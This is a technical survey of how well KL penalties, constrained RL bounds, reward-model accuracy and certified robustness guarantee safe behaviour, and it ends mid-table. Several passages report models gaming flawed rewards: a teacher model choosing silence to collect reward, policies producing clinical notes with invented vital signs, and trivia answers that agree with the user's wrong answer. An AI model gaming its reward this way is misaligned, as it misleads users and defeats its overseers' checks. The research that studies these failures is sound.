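The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, which made mutual silence a reliable source of reward. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and judged the original model better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of pairs and better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%. A budget of 10 nats allows a behaviour with an initial probability of about 1 in 22,000 to become nearly certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, so the 10-nat teacher was probably more than 10 nats from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the original model.

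Silence is a simple behaviour, but the experiment didn't test the part of the theorem about behaviours that are simple to describe because they maximize reward. It did show how little KL a policy needs to switch to a simple pattern and stay there. The teacher used most of its KL budget on the first few replies. After several empty turns, the original model also assigns high probability to more empty turns, so continuing adds almost no KL.

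Total KL matters more than KL per token. Over the 256 tokens of a conversation, 20 nats averages less than 0.08 nats per token, which sounds strict. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations without changing the total budget, the average per token fell, but the share of the teacher's turns that were empty stayed about the same with a 10-nat budget and rose with a 20-nat budget. If a developer limits KL per token instead, the total budget grows with the length of the text, and the model can use all of it on an early switch in behavior.

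Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator as the reference. It ranks its predictors by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a set fraction of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept predictors gives. For example, if one of them gives zero probability to the person deleting a file, the imitator also gives deletion zero probability. If the correct predictor is kept, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so any policy within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the person. Setting the fraction low enough makes the probability that the correct predictor is always kept as close to 1 as desired.

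However, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1 whenever the predictors disagree. The imitator uses the remainder to ask a person for help, so somebody has to be available. An earlier theorem shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so requests must eventually become rare. But the probability of asking at step t could still be t^(−0.34), for example, which would mean about 14,000 requests in the first million steps. The imitator also requires an infeasible amount of computation, and nobody knows how to approximate it well, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. An ensemble of models might be a substitute, but they hesitate to recommend one where errors could be catastrophic, because it may not include the correct predictor. Keeping a model close to human behaviour could also prevent it from doing much better than people.

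### Measuring the wrong distance

For an agent that acts over many steps, the usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies would take in the same situations, but small differences in action can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward puts too much weight on saving money. If a policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step, its actions stay close to the reference policy's and the penalty, which is averaged per step, stays small, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

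They suggest comparing occupancy measures instead, meaning how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. They also suggest replacing KL with chi-squared. Their guarantee assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r under the reference policy. If each gain is measured in standard deviations under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r)·(proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)).

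The square root is the change-of-measure bound from the first section, applied to the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward. For r = 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores, a policy that keeps only the better half of the reference policy's responses has a chi-squared of 1, a proxy gain of 0.80, and a guaranteed true gain of 0.25. A policy that keeps only the top 1% has a proxy gain of 2.67, but its chi-squared is 99 and the formula allows a true loss of up to 4.1. With a correlation of 0.8, the guarantee is therefore useful only for mild optimization.

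Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings. In the traffic control setting, a few automated cars drive among human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true goal is short commutes. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move faster while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. The other settings were pandemic restrictions, the insulin pump, a chatbot trained against a small reward model, and a toy robot that waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better.

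| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
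| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| KL, states only | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared, states only | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |

For the insulin pump, penalties on actions prevented disaster but didn't improve on the reference policy, while every penalty on visited states improved on it substantially. The evidence that chi-squared works better than KL is weaker. In traffic control, chi-squared on states alone did worse than either penalty on actions, and in the pandemic setting KL on states did best. For the chatbot, the advantage of chi-squared was smaller than the variation between KL runs. Picking the best penalty weight also required the true reward. Another neural network estimated the divergences between visited states, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the trained policies.

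For a chatbot that answers only once, comparing actions and comparing visited states are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to give different results for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

Even for single answers, KL and chi-squared penalties place very different limits on how much a policy can favour one response. Huang and colleagues calculate the largest factor by which the optimal policy can raise any response's probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, that factor is about 485 million under the KL penalty alone and 21 when a chi-squared penalty of the same weight (with their factor of ½) is added.

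One of their examples shows why this matters when the data don't cover every response. A safe response has a reference probability of ½ and a true reward of ½. Two rare responses each have a reference probability of 1 in 200. One of them has a true reward of 1, and the other has a true reward of 0, as do all the remaining responses. A set of 100 comparisons misses both rare responses about 13% of the time, and the fitted reward model may then pick the wrong one as good. If it does, the policy that is optimal under the KL penalty with β = 0.1 gives the bad response 60% of the time, and its true reward is 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.26. Adding the chi-squared penalty, with the same faulty reward model, lowers the bad response's share to 3% and raises the true reward to 0.47.

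Huang and colleagues change one line of DPO, replacing the log of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its log. With n comparisons, the resulting policy falls short of any chosen comparison policy by at most a constant times √((1 + χ²)/n), where χ² is the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. The data therefore need to cover only the policy one hopes to match, whereas ordinary DPO needs data that cover every policy it might produce, including the bad ones. The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the reward formula used to fit them and that the model can represent the optimal policy. The constant in the bound also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

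Chi-squared has drawbacks too. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that it could make their training algorithm numerically unstable. It also severely restricts useful changes, since raising the probability of a correct solution from one in a million to one in two takes a chi-squared of about 250,000. Other distances can be worse than KL. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, the best policy raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

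### Accurate on average and wrong where it counts

A developer might hope that training a better reward model would make KL distance matter less. Fluri et al. (2025) asked how accurate the reward model would have to be. They measure a policy's regret on a scale from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. An error-regret mismatch occurs when a reward model has low average error on its training distribution, but the policy that is optimal for it has high regret.

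If the training distribution gives every response some probability, a small enough average error guarantees low regret, but the error must be smaller than roughly the allowed regret times the probability of the rarest response. For a single prompt whose rarest response has a probability of one in a million, keeping regret below 10% requires an average error under 0.00000007 of the reward range. This requirement can't be loosened much, because an error at most √2 times as large can already be unsafe.

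They illustrate the problem with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as in another language or with every space replaced by a cat emoji. At least one style will be very rare in the training data, so the reward model can score harmful answers in that style highly with almost no effect on its average error. More varied data may not help. If 100 bad policies share no responses, then under any training distribution, at least one policy's responses have a total probability of 1% or less. So if the allowed average error is a little above 1%, no training distribution is safe.

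A KL penalty doesn't remove the mismatch between a reward model's accuracy and the regret of the policy optimized against it. If the reference policy gives some bad response a low enough probability for every prompt, then there is a reward model that predicts people's choices well on the reference policy's own responses, but whose optimal policy under the penalty still has high regret. All of these results show only that a bad reward model exists, and ordinary training may never produce it. Fluri and colleagues call their findings weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

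### Labelling where optimization will go

If errors on rare responses are the problem, a developer can look for them before optimizing the model. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer who has a cheap automated judge and can afford expert labels for a few responses. The developer uses the labels to correct the judge, then optimizes the model against the corrected judge. Developers usually label typical responses from the current model, which rarely include the ones the judge overrates.

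Their bound compares the final policy with the ideal policy, the one that optimizing against the true reward would have produced. Each policy's score is its true reward minus the KL penalty, and the two scores differ by at most C·V/(2β). V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error on the distribution the labelled responses came from. C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the final policy, the ideal policy or any policy on a path between them to its probability under that distribution. If optimization might make a response 1,000 times as common as it is among the labelled samples, C is at least 1,000.

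Envelope sampling uses the distribution that minimizes the worst-case C. For each response, it finds the highest probability given by the optimal policy for any reward function within a set distance of the current judge, then rescales these probabilities to sum to 1. To sample from this distribution, the developer trains a model against the uncorrected judge, samples from it and discards some of the samples, keeping a larger share of the unlikely ones. In a simplified case with K equally rare bad responses that together make up a fraction ε of the model's output, ordinary sampling needs on the order of (K/ε)·log K labels, while envelope sampling needs about K·log K.

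They tested this on clinical notes written by a 4-billion-parameter model. The automated judge rewarded complete notes, including ones with invented vital signs. A stronger language model stood in for a physician and labelled eight notes, which another model used to revise the judge's instructions. Training against the judge corrected with ordinary samples raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8% and lowered overall quality from 0.651 to 0.563. With envelope samples, the share fell to 1.0% and quality was 0.658. Envelope samples mainly avoided harm, since quality hardly rose above its starting point.

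A second test used trivia questions where the user had first stated a wrong answer and the judge preferred agreement. Optimizing against the uncorrected judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. With 256 ordinary labels the error rate was still above 33%, while with 256 envelope labels it fell to 2.1%. In this test the researchers calculated the optimal policy directly instead of training a model. The method also assumes that the true reward lies within the chosen distance of the judge. A developer usually can't check this, so the method could miss an error larger than the developer had allowed for.

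### Code that penalizes something else

All these arguments assume that the training code applies the intended penalty. Calculating the KL divergence between two language models exactly would require a sum over all possible responses, so programs estimate it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examine two common estimators. For each sampled token, where π is its probability under the current policy and π₀ its probability under the reference policy, they are

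- K1 = log(π/π₀)
- K3 = π₀/π − 1 + log(π/π₀)

Both estimators give the correct KL on average, and K3 usually varies less. But training depends on the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, and a correct estimate can have the wrong gradient. Changing the weights also changes the chance of sampling each response, and automatic differentiation ignores this. Tang and Munos had already identified errors of this kind earlier in 2025.

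The result depends on whether the program subtracts the KL estimate from the reward as a fixed number or adds it to the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) and differentiates it. If K1 goes into the loss, its average gradient is zero, because probabilities sum to 1 and so the gradient of log π averages to zero under π. The penalty then adds noise but doesn't pull the model towards the reference policy, whatever the value of β.

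If K3 goes into the loss, as in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, its average gradient is that of KL(π₀‖π), token by token. This is the reverse of the intended divergence, KL(π‖π₀), and it penalizes new behaviour much less. Raising a token's probability from one in a million to one half adds 6.2 nats to the intended divergence but only 0.69 to the reversed one.

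If the reward includes K3, the average gradient is the gradient of the intended KL minus the gradient of the token-by-token KL in the opposite direction. Near the reference policy, these two gradients nearly cancel, so almost nothing holds the policy in place. Farther away, the subtracted KL can grow without limit as the policy stops using tokens that the reference policy would use, and training then favours moving even farther away.

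Shah and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems using all four combinations.

| Estimator | Where it goes | What the average gradient penalizes | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | The intended KL | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Nothing | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | The intended KL minus the opposite KL | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | The opposite KL, token by token | Stable |

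With K1 in the loss, the Qwen model became unstable at two of the four penalty weights tested, and the Llama model at three. The correct combination, K1 in the reward, produced models that did better on mathematics and on physics, chemistry and biology questions outside the training task. The mistake of putting K3 in the loss is harder to notice, because training looks normal even though the penalty pushes the model in the wrong direction.

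Putting K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient only if the policy being trained generated the samples. In faster, asynchronous training, a slightly older copy of the model generates them, and none of the four combinations gives the correct gradient. KL penalties still helped stabilize such runs, but a developer can't tell from β how strongly the penalty restrained the model and has to measure the finished model's divergence directly.

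## Do surrogate bounds keep a constrained learner within its limits?

Constrained reinforcement learning gives a learner a reward to maximize and a separate cost to keep below a limit. A robot might earn reward for speed and incur a cost of 1 for each step it spends in a hazardous area. The KL penalties in the previous sections tie a policy to one fixed reference policy. Here the reference is the current policy, which gathered the latest data and changes as training proceeds. Each update looks for a better policy near it, and the guarantee bounds how far the next policy's cost can exceed the limit.

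### Judging a new policy from old data

Running every candidate policy to measure its cost would be slow and, on a real robot, possibly dangerous, so the learner estimates a candidate's performance from data the current policy has gathered. An identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002 shows how to do this and where the estimate goes wrong.

Suppose a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its value, where γ is slightly below 1. Let J(π) be the expected discounted total under the current policy π, and V(s) the expected total from state s onward. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better it is to take action a in state s, and follow the current policy afterwards, than to follow the current policy from the start. Now run a new policy π′ and add up the discounted advantages of its actions. On average, each advantage equals the reward plus γV(next state) minus V(this state). The V terms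 cancel from one step to the next, which leaves the new policy's total minus V of the starting state. Averaging over runs gives

J(π′) − J(π) = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ), with s drawn from d′ and a from π′.

Here d′ is the distribution of states the new policy visits, with later visits discounted. The learner has no data from d′, so the surrogate objective uses d, the distribution of states the current policy visits. The objective accounts for the new policy's actions by weighting each recorded action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The same formulas apply to costs.

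The surrogate's error comes from the shift in visited states. Suppose a robot can walk to a ledge and then lean out, which has a cost of 1. The current policy goes to the ledge 1% of the time and never leans out. A new policy goes there half the time and leans out on half of those visits, so its expected cost is 0.25. The surrogate gives 0.005 because it still uses the current policy's 1% visit rate. The error of 0.245 is the product of the two changes in probability, 0.49 × 0.5. If each probability had risen by only 0.01, the error would have been 0.0001.

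### From the surrogate to a cost limit

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, bounded this error for any two policies. In each state, take the average advantage of the new policy's actions, and let ε be the largest absolute value of this average over all states. Using d instead of d′ changes the overall average by at most 2ε times the total variation distance between d and d′. That distance is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation between the two policies' actions, because one different action can alter all the states that follow. With the factor 1/(1 − γ) from the identity, the error is at most

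2γε/(1 − γ)² × (average total variation).

If the total variation is at most α in every state and every advantage has absolute value at most M, then ε is at most 2αM and the error is at most 4γMα²/(1 − γ)². Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, is based on a bound of this form. An update whose surrogate gain exceeds the bound must improve the policy, but requiring this of every update permits only tiny steps when γ is close to 1. TRPO therefore sets a fixed limit δ on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies and maximizes the surrogate within that limit.

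Constrained policy optimization (CPO) adds the requirement that the surrogate estimate of the new policy's cost stay within the cost limit. Pinsker's inequality turns the KL limit into an average total variation of at most √(δ/2), so the true discounted cost can exceed its limit by at most

√(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε now refers to advantages in cost. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is about 1,400. A cost of at most 1 per step can add up to only 100 after discounting, so the bound is vacuous.

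These settings are ordinary. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) used the same δ and γ to test CPO with a cost limit of 25 per episode. If costs are spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode, that limit corresponds to a discounted cost of about 2.5. Guaranteeing that the discounted cost stays below 5, with ε still at 1, would require a δ of about 0.00000003. The learner also can't measure ε, because ε is a maximum over all states, including those the learner has never visited.

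CPO's working algorithm departs further from the theorem by replacing the surrogate reward and cost with linear approximations, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one based on the Fisher information matrix. It then checks the proposed update against sampled data and shortens the step if the check fails. If the policy is already over the limit and no policy in the trust region appears to satisfy it, CPO takes a step aimed only at reducing cost.

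Achiam and colleagues expected these approximations to cause some violations, so they added a safety margin to the real cost. The margin equaled a learned model's estimate of the probability that the learner would soon enter an unsafe state.

### Do the methods meet their limits in practice?

In the 2017 experiments, simulated robots either ran in a circle that extended beyond a safe zone or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the constrained cost, which included the extra term in every task but one, close to the limit. A competing method, which raises the weight on cost when the policy is over the limit and lowers it when the policy is under, often overshot or undershot the limit during training. Fixing the weight worked worse. With one robot, a weight of 1 led to very high cost, and with a weight of 5 the policy never learned to earn reward.

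OpenAI released a harder set of navigation tasks, Safety Gym, in 2019. Belouadah and colleagues cite its results as evidence that simpler methods can match or beat trust-region methods such as CPO. In 2026 they ran 12 methods on nine tasks from Safety Gym's successor, Safety Gymnasium. The table gives the average cost per episode at the end of training on the four navigation tasks, where the cost limit was 25.

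| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 26.9 | 24.8 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 25.0 | 28.9 | 24.1 | 24.4 |
| Car, reach goals | 27.4 | 28.3 | 26.8 | 24.0 |
| Car, press buttons | 33.3 | 34.8 | 25.8 | 23.4 |

CPO finished over the limit on three of these tasks but stayed well below it when teaching a simulated ant and a humanoid to run. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) introduced a variant, C-TRPO, to keep every policy in the trust region safe. C-TRPO also finished over the limit on three navigation tasks, but met it on all five running and swimming tasks. Its theorem assumes that the learner can identify which policies are safe, but the program estimates this from samples and approximations. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that two other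 methods, PCPO and IPO, earned more reward on such tasks but failed to find a policy that met the limit.

PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the weight of its constraint penalty during training, and CSPO adds a correction whenever the policy is over the limit. CSPO finished within the limit on all nine tasks, but during training it averaged between 13 and 123 violations per run, depending on the task, in runs of 500 rounds of data collection. A final policy that complies therefore doesn't mean training was safe, which matters if training takes place on a real machine.

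*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven constrained methods on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs for each setting. It did not test CPO, but it included FOCOPS, a simpler relative that also uses a trust region. PPO-Lagrangian, which has no guarantee for each update, complied most often, meeting its limit in 96% of the settings, compared with 83% for FOCOPS. But it had the highest reward among the compliant methods in only 2 of the 24 settings, compared with 6 for FOCOPS.

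These violations are far smaller than the 1,400 that the CPO bound allows. The methods often work reasonably well, but the bound doesn't explain why and gives no reason to expect the same on a new task.

All these limits apply to average cost, so a policy can comply even if a few episodes go very badly. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that limiting the average suits costs such as wear or battery use, but not collisions with people, where the right limit is zero. A limit of zero causes a different problem for CPO. Suppose the robot on the ledge earns reward for going there but sometimes leans out. The best policy goes to the ledge and never leans out. In a small example with this structure, Wagner and colleagues prove that CPO never raises the frequency of visits above its starting level, because more visits would raise the cost while the policy still sometimes leans out.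 Their method requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest available cost reduction, which leaves room to learn not to lean out.

### Bounds for long responses

A language model's response is finite and usually gets a single reward at the end, so training normally uses no discounting. With γ = 1, the bounds above become infinite. Li and colleagues use the number of tokens, T, in place of 1/(1 − γ). The state before each token is the prompt plus the text so far, and the surrogate's error comes from the shift in the distribution of that text.

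Let δ now be the largest KL divergence between the two policies at any token, and α the largest total variation. At token t, changing the policy shifts the expected reward by at most 2α and the distribution of the preceding text by at most (t − 1)α. The error at that token is at most twice the product of these two bounds, or 4(t − 1)α². Over all T tokens, the error is therefore at most 2T(T − 1)α², which is at most T(T − 1)δ by Pinsker's inequality. For 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001, this gives the earlier figure of 1,677.

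The improvement comes from a better estimate of how far the text shifts. KL divergence adds up over tokens, and total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. The distribution of the text before token t has therefore shifted by at most √((t − 1)δ/2), which grows much more slowly than (t − 1)α. The resulting bound on the surrogate's error grows as T^1.5. If we instead measure the divergence over the whole response and use it at every token, the bound grows in proportion to T, provided that divergence stays fixed. The table uses a whole-response KL of K = 0.01 nats and, in the last row, α = 0.005 and a whole-response total variation of V = 0.05.

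| Error bound | Value at T = 4,096, δ = 0.0001 | Below 1 at this length only if |
|---|---|---|
| T(T − 1)δ | 1,677 | δ < 0.00000006 |
| (4/3)·T^1.5·δ | 35 | δ < 0.000003 |
| 2T√(δK) | 8.2 | δK < 0.000000015 |
| 4TαV | 4.1 | αV < 0.00006 |

The maximum reward is 1, so even the best of these bounds rules nothing out. At δ = 0.0001, the classical bound falls below 1 only for responses of up to 100 tokens, and the T^1.5 bound only for responses of up to about 380. Proving that an update helps requires an even smaller bound, below the gain the surrogate predicts. For a predicted gain of one percentage point at 4,096 tokens, the T^1.5 bound is small enough only if δ is below about 0.00000003.

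A simpler calculation is more useful in this example. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward can't change by more than the total variation between the two distributions over whole responses, which is 0.05 here. A single update of this size may not raise the average reward, but it can't lower it by more than 0.05. Losses from many such updates can add up.

### Averages, maxima and the rare context

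Every bound in the table depends on the largest divergence at any token, but training programs rarely control this maximum. They usually track averages over sampled text, which can hide large local changes just as averages over prompts can. Li and colleagues prove that limiting the average, however tightly, does not limit the maximum. If two policies differ by 1 nat in a context with probability p and agree everywhere else, the average falls towards zero with p while the maximum stays at 1 nat. A batch of a few thousand responses will almost never include a context that occurs once in a million.

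Qi and colleagues give a bound that needs only an average. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the true gain is at least the surrogate gain minus 4S, where S is the expected sum of the total variation over all tokens. This avoids the rare-context problem, but the bound can never prove that an update helps. The surrogate gain is the average over responses of the reward multiplied by the sum of (ratio − 1) over the tokens. It is at most 2S, because the average of |ratio − 1| at each token is at most twice the total variation. The guaranteed gain is therefore at most −2S, which is negative for any policy that has changed. The bounds that use the maximum can certify an improvement if the step is small enough, because their penalty shrinks with the square of the step while the surrogate gain shrinks only in proportion to it.

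### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

The mismatch between sampling and training software, mentioned in the first section, comes partly from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Sampling software is built for speed and may add in a different order or store numbers less precisely than training software. The effect on one token is usually tiny, but it accumulates over thousands of tokens.

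Larger gaps can arise in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. If two sub-networks have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model uses, and a token's probability can jump from 0.001 to 0.9. Asynchronous training widens the gap further because it uses older copies of the model.

PPO's clipping doesn't repair these gaps because it only removes some tokens' terms from the loss. All tokens share the same weights, so the remaining terms can still change a clipped token's probability. Clipping is also one-sided. When a response scored worse than average, PPO leaves high ratios unclipped so that it can push those tokens' probabilities back down. A token whose probability is 0.001 in the sampler and 0.9 in the trainer has a ratio of 900, and PPO may make a huge correction in response to a rounding error.

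Li and colleagues' method, Trust Region Masking, discards whole responses instead. The sampler saves its probabilities for the full vocabulary at every token. The trainer computes its own probabilities, calculates the exact KL divergence between the two at each token, and discards the response if any value exceeds δ.

The guarantee still requires the divergence to be at most δ in every context that the model could reach. Masking removes nothing if this premise holds, and it doesn't restore the error bound if the premise fails. Li and colleagues say so, and describe masking as a way to test the premise and remove destructive updates. They recommend an acceptance rate above 70%. They also derive a guarantee that doesn't need the premise, but it subtracts the rejection rate from the guaranteed gain, so rejecting 30% of responses lowers that gain by 0.3 on a scale where the maximum reward is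 1.

Masking is also biased against long responses. If one token in 10,000 breaks the limit at random, about 95% of 500-token responses pass, but only 66% of 4,096-token responses do. Rules based on a response's average reduce this bias but give weaker guarantees.

In experiments training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve mathematics problems, PPO clipping widened the gap between the sampler and the trainer and worsened the scores, while masking kept training stable. The limit on the largest divergence was 0.05 nats, 500 times the value in the table. At that limit, the T^1.5 bound for a 4,096-token response would be about 2,600, with each total variation capped at 1. The experiments are evidence that masking stabilizes training, but they don't show that the guarantee held.

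### Limiting divergence directly

In February 2026, Qi and colleagues published divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), an alternative that keeps PPO's structure but changes when a token's term is dropped. DPPO drops the term only if the two policies differ too much at that point and the update would push them further apart. Comparing the policies over the full vocabulary takes a lot of memory, so the standard version compares them on only two probabilities, that of the sampled token and that of all other tokens combined. A fall in the sampled token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 counts as a difference of 0.19, and a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 counts as about 0.01.

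This comparison can underestimate the true divergence but never overestimate it. If the sampled token keeps a probability of 0.2 while the other 0.8 moves to entirely different tokens, the measured change is zero, but the true total variation is 0.8. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about as well in tests. Neither version guarantees that the policy is inside a trust region.

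To test stability, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO came close. Two methods with no trust region collapsed, even with very small learning rates. A method that measured change from probabilities recomputed by the training software, instead of those the sampler had used, also collapsed, as did DPPO when the researchers made the same substitution. Like the unmodified DPPO, Li and colleagues' analysis measures distance from the policy that generated the text.

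A further experiment traced the collapses to a small group of updates. The researchers took an unstable method and blocked only the updates that penalized a token whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilized training, although the blocked updates made up at most 0.5% of the total, too few to have much effect on an average over all tokens. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.8, training collapsed again.

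In five larger experiments, with Qwen models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and scored higher on competition mathematics than the PPO-style baselines, some of which collapsed. DPPO also raised the scores from a learned reward model faster. Those higher scores could reflect over-optimization, but one of the resulting models also had a length-adjusted win rate of about 81% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of response quality. These experiments give good reasons to prefer DPPO's test to clipping, but they cover only particular models and tasks.

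### When the cost itself is learned

No program can count harmful responses exactly, as a simulator can count collisions, so Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) learns its measure of harm from human judgements. Annotators judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately, and the developer fits a reward model to the helpfulness judgements and a cost model to the harmfulness judgements. Training then maximizes the learned reward while keeping the average learned cost within a limit, using a penalty with an adjustable weight, as in PPO-Lagrangian.

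Even a perfect optimizer would enforce only the limit on the learned cost. The true average cost equals the learned average plus the average cost the model misses, which can grow as the policy changes. Suppose the cost model scores one kind of harmful response as harmless, and the starting policy gives such responses 0.1% of the time. By the calculation for KL budgets, a policy 1 nat of KL divergence away could give them 22% of the time without increasing the learned cost.

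Training may push the learner toward responses whose harm the cost model underestimates. The learner maximizes the learned reward minus λ times the learned cost, so underestimating a response's harm by one unit raises its score by λ. When the limit is hard to meet, λ rises, and so does the learner's incentive to find such responses.

CPO's safety margin also used a learned model, but with less risk. The model could only add to a cost that the simulator measured exactly, so a policy that met the limit on the total also met it on the real cost. Errors in the model could make the robot too cautious but couldn't hide a violation. Developers of language models seldom have an exact cost, so they need people to judge a fresh sample of a trained model's responses to find out whether it meets its limit.

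## What does a certified robustness radius promise, and where does it stop?

Unlike the guarantees so far, which concern models that change during training, certified robustness concerns a fixed model whose input changes. A certified radius is a distance from one input within which a classifier's output provably stays the same. Researchers want such proofs because a change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a wrong answer, and because stronger attacks later broke many defences that had passed their first tests.

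A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. Unless stated otherwise, distance below means Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in two lists. A distance of 1 is enough to change one number from 0 to 1, or 1,000 numbers by 8 steps each on the usual 255-step scale.

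### How randomized smoothing produces a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get a certificate from any classifier. A program adds noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each pixel value. The original network is called the base classifier, and this vote defines a new one, called the smoothed classifier.

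Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. The program can't calculate p exactly, so it estimates a lower bound from a sample. If the bound is above ½, the certified radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve: 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16.

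The proof is based on the worst case, which is the base classifier whose vote would change fastest as the image moves. Suppose we know only that 99% of noisy copies get the answer "cat". The vote changes fastest if a single flat boundary separates "cat" from everything else and the image moves straight towards it. For 99% of the noisy copies to land on the "cat" side, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations away, which is a distance of 1.16 when σ is 0.5. After the image moves 0.5, "cat" still gets 91% of the votes. After 1.0 it gets 63%, and at 1.16 it falls to 50% and can lose. No classifier with the same p loses votes faster, so the majority answer can't change within R. No one can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the base classifier might have this flat boundary.

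The number of samples also limits the radius we can certify. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. This gives a radius of 3.81σ. Ten times as many samples would raise the radius to 4.35σ, and reaching 7.62σ, double the original, would take about 500 trillion samples. The confidence level applies to each certificate separately, so a million certificates could include about 1,000 false ones.

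More noise raises the cap but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, a standard test with photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly with σ = 0.25, but it labelled only 44% correctly with σ = 1.

### Certificates without sampling

Other methods avoid sampling error. One uses a bound on slope, like the one in the first section. If the top class leads the runner-up by a margin m, and this margin can change by at most L (a Lipschitz constant) per unit of distance, then the runner-up can't overtake within a distance of m/L. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid L for the whole network, but it is often too large to be useful. For example, twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give an L of more than a million.

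*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this growth by using only layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, so the constant for the whole network is at most 1. The paper reports training networks of this kind with up to 2 billion parameters, while most earlier ones had 32 million or fewer.

Bound propagation starts with a range for each pixel value. It then calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every value each neuron could take. If the lowest possible score for the top class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the answer can't change. Simple versions often produce ranges that are too wide because they ignore how neurons depend on each other. If a lies between 0 and 1, they calculate that a − a lies between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Exact methods avoid this by covering every case, but as of 2019 nobody had scaled them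 beyond networks with about 100,000 neurons.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the current leading methods for Euclidean distance. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least the given radius. CIFAR-10 is a set of 32-pixel-wide images in ten classes.

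| Method | Test | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
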